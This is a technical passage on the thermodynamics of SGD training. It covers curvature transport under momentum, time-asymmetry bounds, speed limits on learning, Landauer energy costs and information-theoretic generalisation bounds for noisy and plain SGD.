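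The balance applies separately to each group of weights that is scale-invariant on its own, such as one channel of a convolutional layer. Groups can satisfy it exactly even while probability circulates between them. Itin simulated two coupled groups whose noise temperatures differed by a factor of about two. Both groups satisfied their balances, but correlations between successive steps showed a probability current within 1% of the predicted size.

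### How curvature changes along an update

Momentum complicates these relations, because each update contains gradients from earlier weights, where the curvature was different. Itin's version of momentum keeps a running average,

m ← μm + (1 − μ)g_B

and the quantity of interest is K = ⟨mᵀHm⟩, the curvature along the new update. Multiplying out gives three parts: μ² times the old average's curvature, a cross term, and a part from the new gradient. The old average is the previous step's update, but H has changed since then because the weights have moved. Keeping track of this change gives the curvature-transport identity:

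K = K₀ + (2μ/(1 + μ)) X + (μ²/(1 − μ²)) (Δ_H − δ)

K₀ is the value K would have in a quadratic valley. X is the cross term's departure from its quadratic value, Δ_H is the average change of mᵀHm from one end of a step to the other with m held fixed, and δ accounts for any drift during the measurement. At μ = 0.9, the coefficient of Δ_H is 4.26, because momentum keeps reusing a direction while the curvature along it changes. The identity holds for any network, with or without a stationary state.

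The main test used 28 runs with momentum 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most runs used the narrow ResNet-18 from the ideal-gas study, and the rest used a ResNet-18 with 176,178 weights and a trained output layer. The networks had either ReLU or Softplus units. Every batch was an independent draw of 128 images. At saved points in each run, Itin sampled possible next updates and measured the loss, gradient and curvature before and after each one.

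On average, the curvature fell along the updates in every setting. In the narrow Softplus network at ηP = 0.001, K was 18% below K₀ on CIFAR-10 and 21% below it on CIFAR-100, and the falling curvature accounted for 16 and 19 of those percentage points. With ReLU on CIFAR-10, the falling curvature accounted for 12 points of a 22% gap between K and K₀. By the identity, the rest must come from X, but the direct measurements of X were too noisy to confirm this.

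The identity is exact, so comparing it with the data tests the measurements, not a theory of training. The identity doesn't predict the sign of Δ_H, which was positive in a smaller model that learned from a fixed teacher network. What determines the sign is unknown.

### A lower bound on time asymmetry

The change of curvature along a step can also show how irreversible training is. For successive weights θ and θ′, Itin uses

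A = (θ′ − θ)ᵀ [H(θ′) − H(θ)] (θ′ − θ)

Because A changes sign when θ and θ′ swap places, a non-zero average gives a lower bound on I, the average log-odds in favour of the correct order that an observer gains from seeing one pair:

I ≥ 2⟨A⟩²/⟨A²⟩

Suppose the curvature falls by a fixed amount in 60% of steps and rises by the same amount in the other 40%. The bound is then 0.08, and the evidence in the sign of A alone is 0.081. A value of 0.1 corresponds to odds of about 1.1 to 1 from a single pair.

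Among runs with no collapsed channels, the average of A was clearly negative in seven of ten on CIFAR-10 and nine of twelve on CIFAR-100. In those runs, the estimated bound ranged from 0.07 to 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.06 to 0.54 on CIFAR-100, with lower confidence limits as low as 0.01.

This test uses only the positions of the weights, so it avoids the difficulty with rotations between position and velocity. The bound ignores the momentum variable and all longer sequences, so it is not the entropy production of the whole optimiser. For plain SGD with weight decay on a scale-invariant network, it adds nothing, since I is already infinite if the length of the weights changes.

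The bound also applies to runs that haven't reached a stationary state, so it doesn't prove that a stationary state has a current. On CIFAR-100, several measures of gradient and curvature were still rising, by 4% to 19% over the measurement period.

### What each relation needs

For the fluctuation theorems, the table refers to σ as Adhikari and colleagues calculated it, which also requires a quadratic valley.

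| Relation | Stationary state | Small steps | Gaussian noise | Symmetry of the network | Independent batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨θ·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨\|g_B\|²⟩ | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Integral fluctuation theorem | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Detailed fluctuation theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entropy relation | Yes | No | No | Scale invariance | No |
| Norm balance | Yes | No | No | Scale invariance | No |
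| Curvature transport | No, if it includes drift | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bound from pairs of states | No | No | No | No | No |

The last column matters because a reshuffled batch depends on the examples already used, so its expected gradient given the past is no longer ∇L. In the reshuffled toy case, θ·∇L averages 0.0053 over an epoch while (η/2)|g_B|² averages 0.055, so Yaida's relation in its original form is wrong by about a factor of ten. If the batch gradient g_B replaces ∇L, the left side also averages 0.055, and the relation holds exactly over whole epochs. Yaida's experiments reshuffled the data but could still succeed because he measured the batch gradient.

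No such substitution makes the curvature-transport identity hold under reshuffling. Its derivation assumes that the error in the new gradient is unrelated to the errors stored in m. With reshuffling, the new error tends to cancel the earlier ones, which adds correlations that the identity leaves out. Itin therefore drew every batch independently. The rescaling holds for any batch order, because it compares two runs that use the same batches in the same order.

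## What limits remain on the speed and energy cost of learning?

Some inequalities also hold without equilibrium. They set a minimum time for moving the weights a given distance, or limit how much a network can learn with a given amount of data or dissipated heat.

### A speed limit for gradient flow

Under gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L, the weights move at speed |∇L| and the loss falls at the rate |∇L|². The total drop in the loss is therefore the squared speed, integrated over the run:

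ΔL = ∫ |dθ/dt|² dt

For a run of length τ between two given points, this integral is smallest if the weights travel in a straight line at constant speed, which gives |θ_τ − θ₀|²/τ. Any detour or change of speed makes it larger, so

τ ≥ |θ_τ − θ₀|²/ΔL

On the loss ½θ², a weight that starts at θ = 1 reaches e^{−2}, or 0.135, after a run of length 2. The squared distance it travels is 0.748, and the loss falls by 0.491. Dividing the first number by the second gives a lower bound of 1.52 on the length of the run. The actual run takes longer because the weight starts fast and slows down as the slope flattens. The gap widens with time, and for a run of length 10 the bound is only 2.0.

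The same argument applies to any sequence of K steps:

K Σ |θ_{k+1} − θ_k|² ≥ |θ_K − θ₀|²

This is pure geometry, so it holds for SGD with any noise, batch order and learning rate. What SGD loses is the link between the squared steps and the drop in the loss. For small η, an SGD step lowers the average loss by about η|∇L|², while its average squared length divided by η is η(|∇L|² + Tr C/B). The second quantity is larger by a factor of

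1 + Tr C/(B|∇L|²)

which is one plus the ratio of the gradient noise scale to the batch size. In the earlier example with Tr C = 1000 and |∇L|² = 1, the factor is 11 at a batch size of 100.

SGD can therefore move faster than the gradient-flow limit allows. In the toy case with η = 0.1, three draws of x = +1 in a row take the weight from −0.2 to 0.125. The loss drops by 0.012, so gradient flow would need at least 8.7 units of time, or 87 steps, to cover the same distance with the same drop in loss. The K-step inequality still holds, with 0.1065 on the left and 0.1058 on the right.

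### From points to distributions

The Wasserstein distance, W₂, measures how far apart two distributions of runs are. Given many runs at the start of training and equally many at the end, we can pair each starting position with a final one and average the squared distance between partners. W₂² is the smallest average that any pairing can achieve. For two Gaussians on a line, it is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, W₂² is 0.09.

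At each point, probability moves with the average velocity v = J/p. Let A, the transport cost, be the average of |v|² over the distribution, integrated over the run. The speed limit becomes

τ ≥ W₂²/A

For gradient flow from a single starting point, A equals ΔL and the bound reduces to the earlier one. For Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature T, A equals the drop in the free energy F = U − TS. This drop equals T times the entropy production, so the same bound also relates speed to irreversibility.

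The K-step version holds for SGD, with the squared steps averaged over runs and W₂² on the right-hand side. The version with entropy production is less useful because plain SGD usually has infinite entropy production, which makes the minimum time zero. Even when the noise is Gaussian, circulating currents weaken the limit because they keep producing entropy after the distribution has stopped changing.

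### How close does training come to the limit?

In *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*, Inbar Seroussi and colleagues compared actual training times with the bound. Their theory covers networks so wide that the outputs change almost linearly with the weights. In these networks, the training error splits into independent parts, or modes, each shrinking at its own rate. A fast mode lowers the loss a lot while moving the weights only a little.

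If the k-th mode shrinks at a rate proportional to k^(−α) and starts with a squared error proportional to k^(−δ), the bound's growth with training time τ depends on α and δ. When δ is below 1 and α is above 1 − δ, the bound grows in proportion to τ, so training stays within a constant factor of the limit. When δ is moderately above 1, the fast modes hold most of the error and the bound grows only as τ^(1 − (δ − 1)/α). With α = 1 and δ = 1.5, for example, making a run 100 times as long makes the bound only ten times as long. In both cases, the weights' path is not much longer than a straight line, and the inefficiency comes from their uneven speed.

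The experiments used a five-layer convolutional network and between 500 and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. To stay close to gradient flow, the researchers trained on the full batch for 200,000 epochs at learning rates of 0.0001 or less. At first the loss fell steeply with little gain in accuracy, and training was far from the bound. From the point where test accuracy reached 12%, just above chance, the training time stayed within a roughly constant factor of the bound. This factor did not seem to grow with dataset size.

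This is good evidence that the weights took a fairly direct path, but "optimal" has a narrow meaning here. The bound takes the final weights and the drop in loss as given, so it can't rule out an equally good solution closer to the start. Multiplying the loss by ten also makes gradient flow ten times faster and the bound ten times lower. In practice, this speedup ends when the steps become too large for the curvature, and Seroussi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound from the continuous model can't be used to find that point. The bound therefore gives no minimum number of SGD steps. The networks also performed poorly, reaching a final test accuracy of 47% on the largest training set.

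### The Epistemic Speed Limit

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) proposes the same kind of inequality as a general law of learning, the Epistemic Speed Limit. Under this law, changing one distribution over models into another in time τ requires "entropy production" of at least W₂²/τ. A footnote defines this term as the transport cost A rather than the usual log-ratio of path probabilities. For isotropic noise at a fixed temperature T, the two differ only by the factor T. As the noise vanishes, the dynamics become gradient flow, for which A equals the drop in the loss but the log-ratio is infinite.

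The paper also equates A with the drop in free energy F, which requires a constant temperature. A learning-rate schedule changes the temperature. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026) adds the missing term, −S dT/dt, which is the rate at which a changing temperature by itself changes F.

The term can be much larger than the transport cost. For example, when a weight in a valley of curvature 1 cools from equilibrium at T = 0.1 to equilibrium at T = 0.01, F drops by about 0.009 however long the cooling takes. The transport cost can be as low as 0.00005 if the cooling is spread over 1,000 units of time.

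The speed limit still holds when the temperature changes, because it depends only on how probability moves. That also means it can't be used to show that a given algorithm will reach its target. In one of Okanohara's examples, the updates can change only the first of two weights. Training that starts at (0, 1) therefore never reaches the origin, even though the distance between them is 1. The revised Part II, from September 2026, withdraws an earlier claim that dissipation generally leads to forgetting. A distribution that moves away and returns unchanged has a positive transport cost but has lost nothing.

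The first paper suggests that the limit counts against claims of "arbitrarily explosive intelligence growth". This conclusion is too strong, because the inequality makes a faster change more costly but sets no upper limit on the cost. Also, the time τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, not a number of seconds, so a computer ten times as fast can carry out the same run in a tenth of the time with the same transport cost.

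### Learning from a given amount of heat

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, limit what a network can learn instead of how fast its weights can move. They model a perceptron that has to memorise random yes-or-no labels for a fixed set of inputs. Its weights move under a learning force and thermal noise. The measure of learning is the mutual information between the true and the predicted label, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Added up over all inputs, it satisfies

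information learned ≤ ΔS + Q

where ΔS is the increase in the entropy of the weights, added up weight by weight, and Q is the heat they release, in units of the thermal energy.

The simplest case has one weight and one label. The learning force pushes the weight towards +3 or −3, depending on the label, and thermal noise spreads it with a standard deviation of 1. If the full force switches on at once, the heat released is 4.5, although the label contains only ln 2, or 0.69, of information. If the force builds up steadily over 100 units of time, the heat falls to 0.09. The efficiency, which is the information learned divided by ΔS + Q, rises from under 10% to more than half. A stronger force makes the label easier to read from the weight but also releases more heat, so an efficiency near 1 requires a strong force that builds up slowly.

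*Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) extends the inequality to a network that learns a rule from a teacher's examples. The inequality limits how much information the network gains about the teacher, but does not directly bound its test error. In a large network trained by the Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when input and label agree, the efficiency stays below 1 even when the network is driven infinitely slowly.

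The inequality needs no stationary state and covers a wide range of learning forces, whether the network trains on all the examples at once or one at a time. However, the force must not depend on the network's fluctuating predictions, and each weight must have its own independent thermal noise. That fits training with added Gaussian noise, as in SGLD, better than plain SGD. In the large-network calculation, Goldt and Seifert also let the examples change much faster than the weights can respond, which averages out the noise that drives SGD.

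### How fast SGD takes up information

SGD's own noise is the starting point for Kobayashi and Dechant (2026), in *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics*. Suppose the source of the data has a parameter Z, such as the slope of a line. The Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of the weights depends on Z:

I_Z = ⟨(∂ ln p(θ|Z)/∂Z)²⟩

Any unbiased estimate of Z from the weights has a variance of at least 1/I_Z, so a high I_Z means the weights can give a precise estimate of Z.

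A step can add no more information than the step itself carries, and the weights may forget some of what they held. For Gaussian gradient noise, the gain in I_Z per step is therefore at most the sum of two terms:

- **Drift:** B ⟨(∂_Z ∇L)ᵀ C⁻¹ (∂_Z ∇L)⟩
- **Noise:** ½ ⟨‖C^{−1/2} (∂_Z C) C^{−1/2}‖²⟩

The drift term measures how much the average update changes with Z, relative to the noise in the same direction. A larger batch raises the drift term by reducing the noise. The noise term measures how much the shape and strength of the noise depend on Z. Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Both terms, like the formula for SGD's entropy production, require noise in every direction.

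In the first test, the labels are y = αx plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and SGD learns the slope α. With inputs of variance 1, each example contains 4 units of Fisher information about α, so a batch of 100 contains 400. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gain peaked at about step 404, where it nearly equalled the bound. The theoretical peak is also 400 per step, so the weight absorbs almost all the information in a new batch. The noise term mattered only early on and had no visible effect on the gain.

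After the peak, forgetting catches up with learning, and I_Z settles at about 80,000, the information in 200 batches.

The second test fitted a sine wave with a weighted sum of fixed bell-shaped curves. The weights gained information about the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase at different times, because each depends on a different mix of steep and flat directions, and the steep directions gained information first. Each direction came close to its own bound at its peak, but the peaks occurred at different times, so the total stayed further below its bound.

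Both models are linear in their weights, and close to the solution their noise is nearly proportional to the curvature, which leaves little or no circulating current. The inequality doesn't require this or a stationary state, but each step must use independent data from the source, as in one-pass training. With a reused dataset, the weights can't hold more information about Z than the dataset contains.

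### The heat from erasing a batch

None of these limits determines how much energy a digital computer uses, which depends on what happens to its bits. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one random bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is now the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, apply this to SGD with a single weight. At each step, the computer loads the current weight and a fresh batch, computes the new weight and erases everything else. Let b be the entropy in bits of one stored example, and b_k that of the stored weight after k steps. The minimum heat for a step is

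k_B T ln 2 · (b_k + Bb − b_{k+1})

When we add up K steps from a known starting weight, the intermediate weights cancel and leave

k_B T ln 2 · (KBb − b_K)

The last term is at most 32 bits for a single-precision number, so the minimum grows in proportion to the number of examples, KB.

Most of b comes from the precision of the numbers. A Gaussian variable stored in single precision has an entropy of about 26.5 bits, of which 24 come from the precision. If signal and noise contribute equally to the label, an input and its label together hold about 52.4 bits. The minimum energy is then 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per example, or 0.15 billionths of a joule for a billion examples. Less noise in the labels lowers this minimum slightly, because the input then predicts more of the label. Calculating the best-fitting line directly, without SGD, has almost the same minimum energy per example.

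This heat is separate from the entropy production of the weights' path. Once the distribution of the stored weight has settled, the irreversible toy chain needs only one bit's worth of heat per step, because each draw of x is one bit. The reversible Gaussian version needs about 26 bits' worth to erase each single-precision x.

The linear growth also depends on what counts as erasure. D'Ambrosia and colleagues assume an endless stream of new examples. If a dataset stays in storage for many epochs, each step erases only a working copy, and a computer could in principle use the original to clear that copy with no minimum energy requirement. The bound also doesn't cover existing versions of SGD that are logically reversible, meaning they keep enough information to recover their inputs.

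### Why real hardware uses far more

The calculation assumes thermodynamically reversible hardware, which no real computer has, but its result is still a lower bound on the heat released by any machine that does the same erasing. That heat equals T times the entropy the machine removes from its registers, plus T times the total entropy that the machine and its surroundings gain. The first term depends only on the distributions of the inputs and outputs. By the second law, the second term can't be negative, and it is zero only for reversible hardware. Fast switching, leaking current, and a mismatch between the actual inputs and the distribution that suits the hardware best all increase it.

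Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, estimates that training a language model with 671 billion weights, only some of them active for each token, takes about 0.1 joules per token on current hardware. If every 16-bit operation erased its 16 bits at Landauer's limit, training would take about 10⁻⁸ joules per token, ten million times less.

D'Ambrosia and colleagues calculate a lower minimum energy because they count the data but not the intermediate results. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, and erasing 17 bits would take at least 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Actual consumption is about 2 × 10¹⁸ times higher.

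*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) puts the energy needed to multiply two numbers and add the result to a register at roughly a trillionth of a joule, enough to erase about 350 million bits at Landauer's limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes such limits as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". Developers can't currently use these limits to tell whether one training method will use less electricity than another.

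Speed limits apply more directly to analogue devices that compute by relaxing under thermal noise, because their temperature and heat are physical. In these devices, the Wasserstein distance sets the minimum work needed to make a change in a given time. In Tkachenko's simulations of a small digit classifier, switching slowly between inputs took work within 4% of this minimum. *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (2026) reports that loading images gradually brought another digit classifier to within about 40% of the minimum without loss of accuracy. Both results concern the use of a trained network rather than its training.

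Tkachenko derives that when such a device is trained, the motion of its weights produces heat equal to the drop in the average loss times 1 + R. If all weights are equally mobile, R is Tr C/|∇L|², and 1 + R is the same factor that relates SGD's squared steps to its progress at a batch size of one. In a simulation with 1,510 weights, the heat was proportional to the prediction but about three times as large.

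Tkachenko also estimates that training needs at least about k_B T of energy per weight, however slowly it runs, because thermal motion would otherwise blur the learned weights. For 671 billion weights, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules for the whole training run. This is a rough criterion for reliable learning, not a proven minimum. The estimate also leaves out control, data conversion and the storage of the finished weights, which dominate the energy use of real devices.

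## Can generalisation be bounded if SGD never equilibrates?

A network that takes up too much information from its training data can do worse on new data, because weights that record the details of particular examples may fit little else. The generalisation gap measures this as the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the N training examples.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound the gap using the mutual information I between the weights and the training set. For a loss that always lies between 0 and 1,

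|average gap| ≤ √(I/(2N))

where the average covers both the choice of training set and the randomness of training. To see why, compare the real weights with weights trained on a separate dataset from the same source. The separate weights have never met the N examples, so their average gap is zero. I measures how easily an observer could tell the two cases apart. If the observer can hardly do so, the loss on the N examples must be nearly the same in both.

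With 50,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if I is at most 1,000 nats, or 0.02 nats per example (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A network that memorises random yes-or-no labels stores at least 0.69 nats per example, so the bound is at least 0.59. The actual gap is 0.5, because the network makes no errors on the training set and gets half of all new examples wrong.

### What equilibrium offers

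If training ended in a Gibbs distribution at a known temperature T, there would be no need to measure I. Xu and Raginsky give a bound for this case, again for losses between 0 and 1:

|average gap| ≤ 1/(2NT)

The bound is about 0.006 at N = 50,000 and the temperature of 0.0016 from the earlier examples, however many weights the network has. At T = 1/N, the temperature of the Bayesian posterior, it is 0.5, which rules out very little.

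*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information* (Aminian, Bu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the bound with an exact formula. The average gap equals T times the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the real weights and the separately trained ones, one in each direction. The first is I. When we add the two, everything in the Gibbs formula cancels except the difference in loss divided by T. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) extends the analysis to the zero-temperature limit, where the algorithm minimises the training loss.

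These results apply only once the weights have reached the Gibbs distribution, and on a landscape with barriers that can take exponentially long.

### Adding up information step by step

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, avoid the stationary state by following the run itself. Suppose each step adds independent Gaussian noise with variance s² to every weight, and no gradient is longer than G. The noise partly hides the example used in that step, so the step can reveal only a limited amount about it. Over K steps with d weights,

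I ≤ Σ_k (d/2) ln(1 + η_k²G²/(d s_k²)) ≤ Σ_k η_k²G²/(2s_k²)

For Langevin dynamics, s² = 2ηT, so each step adds at most ηG²/(4T) nats. With η = 0.1, G = 1 and T = 0.0015625 (the unrounded temperature), that is 16 nats per step. For 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap reaches 1 and becomes useless after 6,250 steps, or four epochs at a batch size of 32.

The bound grows because it adds up all the information the weights could have gained and subtracts nothing for what they lose. A falling learning rate slows the growth. If η falls as 1/k at a fixed temperature, the total grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps.

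Wenlong Mou and colleagues derived two bounds by other methods in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (2017). Pensia and colleagues note that one shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N, but covers only the final weights and uniform sampling of the data. The other can stay finite in long runs with weight decay, but depends on the size of the gradients during training. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares a gradient-based bound of this kind with the measured generalisation gap in a small SGLD experiment. The bound was much larger, but the paper still describes gradient size as a useful indicator.

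### A bound from the second law

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, remove both the training time and the gradients from the bound. Their theorem covers any process whose transition probabilities, for a given dataset, depend only on the current state and stay the same over time. The process must have a stationary distribution of the form

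p∞ ∝ ν exp(−Ψ), with Ψ ≥ 0

where ν is a distribution chosen without looking at the data. If training starts from ν, then at any chosen time, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of dataset,

average gap ≤ √((Ψ₀ + ln(1/δ))/(2N))

Here the gap is measured in a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, and Ψ₀ is the average of Ψ at the start. For Langevin dynamics Ψ = L/T, so Ψ₀ = L₀/T, where L₀ is the average starting loss.

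The proof has three steps:

1. Apply the same update to two distributions, and they can only become harder to tell apart. Since p∞ doesn't change under the update, the divergence of the current distribution p_t from p∞ can never increase. This is a general form of the second law of thermodynamics.
2. For Langevin dynamics, writing this out in terms of ν cancels the unknown normalising constant of p∞ and leaves KL(p_t‖ν) ≤ (L₀ − L_t)/T, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and L_t is the average loss at time t. In thermodynamic terms, the free energy cannot rise.
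3. A standard result from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the gap of random predictors, turns a small divergence from ν into a small gap.

A binary classifier that starts with no preference has a logistic loss of about ln 2. With N = 50,000, temperature T = 0.0015625 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.067 regardless of the number of training steps. It falls below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, only if T is above about 1.4/N. For the bound to reach 0.1, T must be about 35/N.

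The theorem does not require the process ever to reach p∞. It does not require detailed balance either, so it still holds when there is a circulating current, although the current makes p∞ hard to calculate. Harel and colleagues also show that a process can generalise at the start of training and in the long run but not in between.

In the experiments, a network learned to sort handwritten digits into two groups using SGLD. At T = 2.5/N, the training error was 2.8% and the test error 3.6%, while the bound on the gap between them was 38 percentage points. The bound is loose, but adding it to the training error still limits the test error to about 41%, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing. With no added noise, the test error was 2.3% and the bound was above 100%. The theorem assumes continuous time, but training used finite steps, so even these bounds are approximate.

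The bound on the gap between training and test error is tighter at higher temperatures, but a small gap doesn't help if both errors are high. Noise at temperature T adds about T/2 to the training loss for every steep direction, so at T = 0.0015625, 100 steep directions add about 0.08 and 10,000 add about 8. In linear regression with d weights, Harel and colleagues find that the noise is harmless and the bound useful when 1/T is much larger than d and much smaller than N.

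The starting distribution must also match the weight decay, or the weights must start uniformly distributed in a box and stay inside it. A mismatch adds a penalty for every weight. If the weight decay is twice as strong as the value that matches the starting variance, the penalty is 0.15 nats per weight, which for a million weights is enough to push the bound above 1 at N = 50,000. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because a large enough network with no regularisation can eventually memorise random labels.

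### Why plain SGD is harder

Pensia and colleagues state that their results do not apply to SGD without added noise. One pass of the toy case, θ → 0.9θ + 0.1x from a starting weight of 0, shows the problem. At this learning rate, no two sequences of +1 and −1 give the same final weight. The exact final weight therefore determines every example, and after 1,000 examples I is 693 nats. The loss ranges from 0 to 2, so the mutual-information bound doubles to 1.18, regardless of the number of examples. The true average gap is 1/N, or 0.001 for 1,000 examples. If x is Gaussian, I is infinite after a single step.

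Almost all this information sits in distant decimal places that hardly affect the loss. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore add noise only in the analysis. Alongside the real weights θ_k they define a noisy copy,

θ̃_{k+1} = θ̃_k − ηg_k + noise

where g_k is still the batch gradient at the real weights, so training itself is unchanged. For a loss between 0 and 1, they obtain

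|average gap| ≤ √((1/N) Σ_k (η_k²/s_k²)(V_k + Γ_k)) + |Δ|

V_k is the average squared distance between the batch gradient and the gradient of the loss on new data. Γ_k measures how much the gradient on new data changes when the accumulated noise moves the weights. Δ accounts for the return from the noisy weights to the real ones, and equals the difference between the noise's effects on the test loss and on the training loss. With more virtual noise, the noisy weights contain less information about the training data, but Γ and Δ tend to rise. The bound holds for every noise schedule fixed in advance, so we can use the schedule that makes it tightest.

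In the toy case, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the final weight cuts the information from 693 nats to less than 1. If we clip the noisy weight to keep its loss between 0 and 2, the information bound falls from 1.18 to about 0.04. Δ is almost zero because the noise raises the training and test losses nearly equally.

The guarantees for general smooth losses are weaker. For one pass with small batches, Neu and colleagues get a bound that shrinks as N^(−1/3), but only with a learning rate proportional to 1/N. The learning rates then add up to the same total for any dataset size, so more data does not let the weights move further. At the more usual rate of 1/√N, their bound does not shrink. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why SGD would follow a path on which V, Γ and Δ are small.

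Using noise of the same strength in every direction makes the bound looser than necessary, because the loss tolerates much more noise in flat directions. Neu and colleagues allow any fixed noise shape. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the shape depend on the run so far, for example on running averages of past gradients like those in Adam. Past gradients carry information about the data, so the bound generally gains a term for the difference between the adapted noise and a reference that does not depend on the data in this way. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) also perturbs the weights, and keeps the logarithm in each step's information term, which limits the contribution of steps whose gradients vary widely.

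### Limits of the information approach

For some easy problems, such as finding the cut-off that separates low numbers from high ones, the output of any successful learner must contain a lot of information about its training data. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) cites an earlier proof that every algorithm able to learn such cut-offs reveals an unbounded amount of information. It also shows that in convex problems, the information about the data needed for a good solution can grow with the number of weights, even when the number of examples needed does not.

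Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) prove in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* that the main versions of the approach (mutual information bounds, their conditional variants and PAC-Bayes bounds) cannot establish the best possible worst-case rate for gradient descent in convex problems. Analysing a copy of the final weights with Gaussian noise added does not solve the problem either. These results concern worst cases, so such bounds can still be good on particular problems.

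Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, improve these bounds by replacing I, the information that the weights hold about the whole dataset, with the information they hold about each example. In the Gaussian toy case, the other examples act as noise that hides each one, so the final weight holds only 0.105 nats about the latest example and less about earlier ones. For any loss between 0 and 1, the bound is about 2.2/N, although the information about the whole dataset is infinite. In a network with more weights than examples, this approach may fail because the weights have room to record each example separately.

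*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) goes further for convex problems with bounded weights and gradients. It recovers bounds from stability theory, which asks how far the final weights depend on any one example:

average gap ≤ (2G/N) Σ_i E‖θ_K − E[θ_K | all examples except i]‖

In the two-valued toy case, G = 2 and the distances add up to 1, so the bound is 4/N, while the true gap is 1/N. The information term is zero in this proof, so the limits on information do not apply to it.

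### Changing learning rates, uneven noise and single passes

The bounds differ in which departures from a heat bath they tolerate.

| Bound | Changing learning rate | Anisotropic noise | One pass over fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs distribution | No | No | No |
| Pensia and colleagues | Yes, if set in advance | Yes for batch noise, but needs added Gaussian noise | Yes |
| Harel and colleagues | Yes at a fixed temperature | Only if p∞ is known | No |
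| Neu and colleagues | Yes, if set in advance | Yes | Yes |

In Langevin dynamics, changing the learning rate at a fixed temperature only changes how fast the dynamics run, so the second-law bound still holds. In SGD, lowering the learning rate also lowers T, so p∞ changes. The proof extends to this case for isotropic noise if the weight decay falls with the temperature. At a fixed temperature, KL(p_t‖ν) + L_t/T cannot rise. Lowering the temperature from T₁ to T₂ raises it by L_t(1/T₂ − 1/T₁), which is small if the loss is already low.

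The earlier classifier starts with a loss of ln 2. If we lower T tenfold once its average training loss has reached 0.05, the bound rises from 0.067 to 0.086. If the whole run had been at the lower temperature, the bound would have been 0.21.

Anisotropic noise weakens the bound more. One example is a bowl-shaped loss whose minimum lies at the centre of the starting distribution, which has a variance of 0.01 per weight. With thermal noise at T = 0.0015625, a direction of curvature 1 adds 3.2 nats to Ψ₀ and one of curvature 0.01 adds 0.032. With noise proportional to the curvature and a stationary variance of 0.0015625, every direction adds 2.7 nats, however flat it is. A million weights then add 2.7 million nats, which makes the bound useless for 50,000 examples. A direction with no noise can make Ψ₀ infinite.

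Noise that shrinks as the loss falls also weakens the bound. Harel and colleagues analyse isotropic noise with variance proportional to L + α. The potential Ψ is then (1/T + 1) ln(1 + L/α), which grows without limit for any positive loss as α approaches zero.

The theorem does not apply to a single pass either, but for a different reason. Once we fix the dataset, each step uses a different known example, so the transition probabilities change from step to step. Neu and colleagues' bound is easier to interpret in this case because V_k is the ordinary variance of the batch gradient. That no longer holds in later passes, because the weights already depend on the examples in the batch.

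### Scoring each example before using it

One-pass training also allows a much simpler guarantee. Before SGD uses an example, the weights depend only on earlier examples, so the new one is a fair test of them. For independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average test loss along the run ≤ average loss before each update + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

This follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far the total winnings from a series of fair bets are likely to stray from zero. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.0015. Every example in a batch counts towards the million, because the program scores the whole batch before updating the weights.

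The guarantee does not require a stationary state, Gaussian noise or small steps, and it does not depend on the number of weights. It also covers momentum and Adam, and the learning rate can depend on earlier results. In the toy case, once the weight has settled, the loss before each update averages 0.526, which is exactly the average test loss. Scoring 1,000 used examples again with the final weight gives 0.525 on average, lower by the gap of 1/N.

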